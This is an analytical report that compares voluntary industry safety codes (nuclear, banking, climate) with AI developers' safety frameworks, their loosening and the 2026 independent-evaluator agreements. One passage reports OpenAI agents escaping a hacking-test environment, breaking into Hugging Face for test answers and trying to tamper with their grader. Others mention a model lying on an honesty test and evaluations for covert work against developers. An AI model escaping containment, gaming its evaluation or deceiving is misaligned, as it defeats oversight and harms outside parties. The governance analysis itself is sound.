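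American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that the industry pays for INPO's work.

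INPO also had an easier job than most trade associations. It had few members, and in its early years many of them were local monopolies. Unlike chemical companies, which sell to the same buyers, these utilities lost little by helping one another.

### Ten banks and the Equator Principles

In the early 2000s campaigners began to blame banks for the dams, mines and pipelines they paid for. A bank that made stricter demands on a borrower risked losing the loan to a rival. In June 2003 ten banks, including Citigroup, Barclays and ABN AMRO, adopted the same conditions. They based these Equator Principles on the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that finances private companies, so they did not have to negotiate their own from scratch.

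A member bank sorts each project by its environmental and social risks. For a risky project, the borrower has to assess the likely harm, consult the people affected and agree to a plan for reducing that harm. The bank writes the plan into the loan contract, so a borrower that ignores it can end up in default. Independent consultants review the riskiest projects. Nobody audits the banks, but the association can remove those that fail to report.

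Members have made the rules more demanding three times.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Rules cover projects costing $50 million or more |
| 2006 | Threshold falls to $10 million |
| 2013 | Rules extend to some corporate loans; large emitters must report their greenhouse gases |
| 2020 | Assessments cover climate risks; stronger rules on consulting Indigenous peoples |

Membership grew to about 130 institutions over the same period. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend this pattern, in which a few keen founders strengthen the rules as others join. It probably helped that several banks usually share the loan for a large project. A bank that wants to lend alongside members often has to accept their conditions anyway, so it loses little by joining.

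It is less clear that the principles changed what banks finance. Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the Equator*, found that members were larger than other banks and had stronger social and environmental policies, which suggests that banks that already had these traits were more likely to join. Shareholders hardly reacted when a bank joined, so they do not seem to have expected it to give up much profitable business. Good evidence on the projects is scarce, partly because banks do not publish the applications they turn down.

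Most of the banks that financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline were members. The Standing Rock Sioux opposed the pipeline, which passes close to their reservation, and large protests followed in 2016. At the time, the rules mainly required a project in a rich country such as the United States to comply with that country's own laws. The scandal led the members to tighten this requirement in the 2020 version, too late to affect the pipeline.

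Four of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, left in March 2024. The other members carried on without them.

### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, hosted by the UN Environment Programme, promised to bring the emissions they financed down to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting industries. The alliance gained members quickly, reaching nearly 150 at its peak, as AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports, and then lost its most important ones within months.

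| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 43 banks launch the alliance |
| October 2022 | 19 Republican state attorneys general begin investigating the six largest American members |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | All six leave |
| January – March 2025 | Large Canadian banks leave, and Japanese banks begin to |
| April 2025 | Members loosen the rules, no longer requiring targets in line with 1.5°C |
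| July – August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| October 2025 | The remaining members vote to close the alliance |

Insurance Journal (2025) notes that some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law. They argued that banks were jointly withholding credit from oil and gas companies. The alliance could reply that each bank set its own targets and chose its own customers. No court decided whether the alliance was legal, but an investigation is expensive even for a bank that expects to win.

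The dates suggest that the legal threat alone was not enough to make the banks leave. The six American banks stayed for two years after the state investigations began, then all left over about five weeks, starting a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By then federal officials were likely to take the states' side. The effect of the election is hard to separate completely from that of the legal threat, because in late November 2024 Texas and ten other states also sued three large asset managers over similar climate commitments. One of the three, BlackRock, left the asset managers' own climate group in January, and the group soon suspended its activities, according to ESG Dive (2025).

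Some of the political pressure came through public contracts rather than competition law. Texas restricts these contracts with companies it considers to be boycotting fossil fuels. Its attorney general was reviewing whether several member banks could keep working on the state's municipal bonds, and he ended the reviews when they left the alliance. Texas was a customer punishing banks for joining, the opposite of what campaigners had hoped customers would do.

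The cost of keeping the promise seems to have mattered less, at least at first. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used lending records from 19 European countries and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut their lending to polluting companies any more than other banks did. Members therefore probably gave up few loans. But lending to oil and gas companies had become more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the 2030 targets were getting closer. Wells Fargo dropped its own target for financed emissions within three months of leaving, which suggests that at least one bank wanted to end the promise as well as the membership.

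Barclays gave a further reason in August 2025, saying that after most global banks had left, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Each departure gave the next bank less reason to stay, which is Granovetter's chain in reverse. The looser rules of April 2025 made membership less demanding but did not stop the departures. The American banks had left because of what membership exposed them to. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty likewise did so when their circumstances changed, though the treaty's terms had not.

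Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's guidance on setting targets is still available to any bank.

### Comparing the four

| | To join, a company had to | Outside checks | Penalties | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Adopt management codes with no pollution limits | None at first; certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion possible, but unused in the first decade | Published each plant's emissions |
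| INPO | Accept inspection against detailed standards | Staff from rival plants; separate NRC inspections | Bad grades in front of peers; dearer insurance | Could shut a plant |
| Equator Principles | Apply common conditions to large project loans | Consultants review risky projects, but not banks | Removal for failing to report | Supplied the standards, through the World Bank |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Set its own targets under shared guidelines | Few | Loss of membership at most | UN hosted it; American officials attacked it |

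A demanding entry standard does not seem to be enough to change how members behave. Responsible Care had over 100 practices and the banking alliance had a goal for 2050, but neither clearly changed what members did about pollution. In the studies of certification, outside checks did not clearly help either when a bad result had no consequences. At INPO, by contrast, a bad inspection affects a chief executive's standing, the insurance bill and possibly the licence to operate.

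The cases differ most in how much support they had from the state. American officials backed INPO and helped drive banks out of the alliance. If they had opposed INPO and supported the alliance, both codes would have had different histories. However, four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since INPO met nearly all of them.

### Rehearsals for law, or substitutes for it

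Supporters of voluntary codes see them as a way to test and correct rules before they become law. Companies often know more than regulators about what is practical. A company that already follows a rule also has less reason to lobby against a law requiring it, and may want its rivals to bear the same cost. In 1993 the NRC made systematic training compulsory for nuclear plant staff, and it accepts the industry's own accreditation of training programmes as meeting its standards.

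Critics answer that companies often write a code to avoid a law. When political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, American power companies relied on their own voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme under which large investment banks had assessed their own risks. The commission's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed".

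In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, published a recommended practice for managing safety in offshore drilling. The US government made it compulsory 17 years later, in October 2010, and only after the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded that April, killing 11 men. In the intervening years the association opposed stricter regulation. The commission that investigated the spill wanted the industry to set up its own version of INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety body, to supplement government inspection and be independent of the association.

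The nuclear industry may soon test that condition. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Meanwhile, several new reactor companies are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier scheme by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

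## How have AI developers' safety commitments grown and shrunk since 2023?

Much like the chemical industry's first code, AI developers' first commitments set out broad practices, with no outside checks or penalties. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges to the White House. The pledges included red-teaming, in which insiders and outsiders attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

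*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first seven companies made their promises only for models more powerful than any yet released. A company behind the leaders might never build such a model. When a second group of companies joined, the White House made the pledges stricter by extending them to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

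### The sequence to August 2026

| Date | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make pledges to the White House | Starting point |
| September 2023 | Eight more join, and the pledges cover more models | Widening, deepening |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework | Deepening |
| December 2023 – May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish theirs | Widening |
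| May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, promise frameworks at Seoul | Widening, slight hardening |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing before release | Deepening |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies sign pledges of their own | Widening |
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum announces an agreement to share information on threats | Deepening |
| April – September 2025 | OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind loosen parts of their frameworks | Backsliding, with some deepening |
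| August 2025 | EU duties begin, with a code for meeting them | Hardening |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Hardening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Backsliding |
| July 2026 | Illinois passes a law requiring outside audits from 2028 | Hardening, deepening |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers | Hardening |

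The Seoul promise made the commitment slightly firmer because companies made it jointly and in front of governments. Signers included Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had published one and 13 that had promised to but had not yet done so. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. That left eight of the 20 signers without a published framework ten months after the deadline.

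Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they were among the 17 Chinese companies that made pledges through a national industry alliance in December 2024. Those pledges covered red-teaming and dedicated safety teams. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no full framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai by June 2026, although an earlier assessment by the institute had credited Z.ai with one.

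The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include the largest American developers, put one of the White House pledges into practice. Its members share ways to bypass a model's safeguards, signs of attempted theft, and evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the arrangement and that the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share. Such sharing is relatively easy to agree on, because a company that warns its rivals about a new attack gives up little and may hear about the next one from them.

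The American government's review of models before release is voluntary too. Under the August 2024 agreements, a testing institute in the Commerce Department can examine major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reports, however, that in June 2026 the department itself used an export-control directive, citing national security, to order Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release.

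### One promise in six texts

Unlike the 2023 pledges, Anthropic's framework set a level of danger at which the company would have to stop. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The procedures came in levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

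| Text | If safeguards fall behind | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | One company |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Do not develop or release a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | 16 companies, then 20 |
| EU code, July 2025 | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Signatories, as a way to meet a legal duty |
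| Twelve frameworks, December 2025 | Eight set conditions for halting development, nine for halting release | Each company, under its own policy |
| California's law, January 2026 | Follow the published framework, which need not include a promise to stop | Large developers, by law |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | One company |

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described its pause commitment as unilateral and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the ideas behind these policies had helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe.

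Anthropic has an interest in claiming this credit, but the claim is largely right. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also treat the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. But others were also pushing for such frameworks. METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and the British government was asking companies for them before its summit that November. Rivals might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example, though probably later.

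Anthropic also reduced some of the uncertainty about what safeguards cost. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable, and some other companies have since built similar filters. This is a modest example, outside manufacturing, of the effect Hale expects early movers to have.

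The promise to stop became more binding but less precise as it spread. Anthropic had described in some detail the safeguards required for its next safety level. At Seoul, each company could set its own limits. The EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but lets the company define them. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, a company proceeds only when it deems the risk acceptable. California's law requires developers to describe how they set their thresholds. Abbott and Snidal count both precision and legal force as parts of hardness, so by their definition the commitment became harder in legal force and softer in precision.

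### Who signed in Europe, and what the states added

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

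Meta refused to sign the code, but like any company that stays outside it, Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Holdouts therefore weaken the code less than they weaken most voluntary agreements. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, whether or not they have signed any voluntary commitments. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this is the first such requirement in any state.

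### How companies have scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They searched for public evidence from each of the 16 signers up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

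A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly. Some signers barely develop models and have few weights to protect. Still, two years after the pledges, nobody outside the companies could tell whether most signers had kept the pledge to protect model weights, because the White House had not set up a way to check.

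The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The Forum may have helped them, but a selection effect is at least as likely, because companies that already had large safety teams had the most reason to sign first.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

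The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a dedicated executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk executives and internal audits for decades, so AI developers could copy them fairly quickly. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. These safeguards will be much harder to improve because nobody yet knows which ones would work.

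On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders scored best. The larger developers may be able to learn from the smaller ones. But smaller developers may also find it easier to promise a great deal, because they are less likely to build a model that triggers the promise.

The *AI Safety Index* grades conduct as well as written policy. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Scores in the table range from 0 (worst) to 4.3 (best).

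| Company | Signed at Seoul | Has published a framework | EU code, August 2025 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not signed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | 0.65 |
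| DeepSeek | No | No | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed | 0.33 |

Mistral signed both agreements but came last, below Meta, which refused the code and came fourth. Signing is evidently a poor guide to the rest of a company's conduct, even though the index gives some credit for it. The scores also reflect much besides safety frameworks, including military work and harm to users. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, let each expert decide how to weigh each piece of evidence.

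These three assessments measure different things, so the fall from 53% to 18% does not mean that companies got worse. Only the index comes out regularly. Since its winter 2025 edition, Meta's grade has risen, and xAI's and DeepSeek's have both fallen to an F.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

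OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. Google DeepMind's revision that September let it defend a release by arguing that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models. The order of events suggests that the exception may have spread from company to company, much as the frameworks did, but the companies faced the same competition and each could have thought of it independently.

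These exceptions are dangerous because one company's use of them can justify another's. Suppose two companies release models in the same week that could each guide a novice through making a weapon. Each can argue that its own model adds little because the other is available anyway. The public would then have two such models instead of none, without either company having broken its policy. Meta's framework has a related weakness, since its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

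The case for these exceptions is that a company that holds back alone may lose its place to a less careful one without making anybody safer. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has raised this problem with fixed thresholds. A well-designed conditional commitment could deal with it, but that requires a trusted party to collect the promises and check whether the conditions hold, and the exceptions in the frameworks have none. Each company judges its rivals' safeguards for itself, usually with little information and a commercial interest in the answer.

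Other changes were harder for outsiders to notice. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. Its September revision kept the words "substantially accelerating" but removed the number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes in either company's new version. But the same Google DeepMind revision extended the framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own and models used inside the company.

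Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety commitments, which shows how a rule can loosen when a company has trouble meeting it. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In the next version of its policy, it extended the interval to six months, reasoning that rushed tests are worse (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand.

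### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophes unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version drops this general commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most government-backed thieves moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

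Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests for biological knowledge while slower, better studies gave unclear results. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to build. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

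Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could mean stopping work. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict promise to stop can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy, at least when the company runs and judges the tests itself.

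Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had broken trust. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

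Williams and Freund were unhappy with the revision at first and then warmed to it. They thought a company that could not build the required safeguards in time could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper but use the exception for rivals, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option. They also stressed that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

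That choice leaves out the promise's value before anyone tested it. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Until then, the promise gave governments and competitors some reason to believe that one leading company would stop. In Granovetter's model of crowds, someone has to be willing to act before anyone else does. Anthropic had presented itself as that actor, but it now waits for others before adopting its most demanding safeguards.

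Anthropic kept one exception. It will delay further work if it has, or is about to have, an AI system that can automate top-level research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is the situation in which pausing would put it at the least disadvantage, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

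OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The institute found that both companies, along with Meta, had also weakened their own promises to pause. The dates therefore only partly support the claim by one of the index's reviewers that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic has since tightened some of its commitments. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, ask for external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. It has also met some goals it had described as non-binding. One was to build an internal system for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company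 met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The company had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching the goal, so it was probably not a formality, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

### Disputed releases

A company can keep a strict written rule but interpret it loosely when a product is ready. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases, and Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

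In August 2025 xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the limit matters more for coding models, because they often act on their own, which arguably makes dishonesty more dangerous. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

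In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Outside analysts Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear.

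The same month, Google released an update to a reasoning mode called Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a difficult test, against 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance improves materially. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the existing model. The spokesperson later said that Google had done extra tests and found the mode safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and the Midas Project suspects that the new mode had been running on that model.

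The xAI case is the clearest, because the company had named a test and a number. The other two cases depend on what words such as "meaningful" cover, and no independent body could settle the question before release. Precise promises are easier to enforce, which may be one reason companies have been removing numbers from their frameworks.

### Do the laws stop further loosening?

Under California's law, a company that breaks its published framework can be fined, and one that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The unexplained edits of 2025 would now need an explanation. But the law doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year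 in early 2026. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and the maximum European fine would be about $600 million.

SB 53 may encourage companies to promise less. A company risks a fine for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a vague one, so it has the same reason to hold back as a government whose first pledge becomes its minimum. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the worst risks and meet legal requirements elsewhere. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, which had been in the scaling policy and so was not enforced by California.

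The EU code sets a higher minimum, since a signatory would break it by going ahead despite risks it had found unacceptable. Anthropic removed the promise to stop from its own policy, but it signed the code, so a version of that promise still applies to it in Europe. However, the company decides which risks are acceptable, and the European Commission had only just gained the power to impose fines by August 2026. It is still unknown how much the Commission will defer to a company's judgement.

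The audits in Illinois should make it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks, but not to write weak ones. Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board, supervised by a federal regulator, does for American company accounts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that prescribing so little is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the right standards. An independent body could answer much of that objection because it can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

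The state laws could also disappear. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

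## Can rival AI developers agree to slow down together?

By December 2026 the leading American developers had promised to let outsiders check their safety controls, but they had not publicly agreed on any limit on how fast they would improve their models. Several of their leaders had said they favoured slowing down. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, partly because it could not count on its rivals to pause too.

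### From the June call to the White House accord

On 4 June Anthropic again proposed a pause, this time for other developers as well. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems may become able to design and build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that if there were reliable ways to check compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier did so too.

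This conditional commitment is very soft. It names no rivals, no level of danger and no date, and it depends on a checking system that nobody has built. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would require specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

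The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. They also tried to tamper with the system that graded them. The damage was small, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

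Amodei cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
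2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that companies should halt development.

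The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports three replies to the call. Only Altman made a promise, quickly pledging that OpenAI would also accept "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work.

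On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which differs a good deal from what Amodei had asked for.

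| | Amodei's essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Permanent team with employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| What they check | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | Whether the company's own controls work as intended |
| Inside the company | More effort on safety research | A team to check the controls, and a board committee to oversee them |
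| Pace of progress | Limits that companies agree on together | No limit; regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Role of law | Governments should require evaluators at every frontier company | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later |

The accord extended the promise of outside evaluation from two companies to six by weakening it. An auditor who visits once a year might satisfy the wording. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

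AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that every frontier developer that signed already had a safety team, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it commits companies to roughly what they were already doing.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic was the first to bring in independent evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

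| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of internal risk teams; no veto over findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
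| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in one very large training run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, by looking inside the model | "Deep access"; results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's staff at Anthropic have desks and company laptops, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside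 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

OpenAI's terms are weaker than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual evaluators and limit what they see. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

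In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he thinks they may well satisfy the White House accord. But he notes that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's pledge. The weak accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the promise its chief executive had made 17 days earlier. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it could still deepen them.

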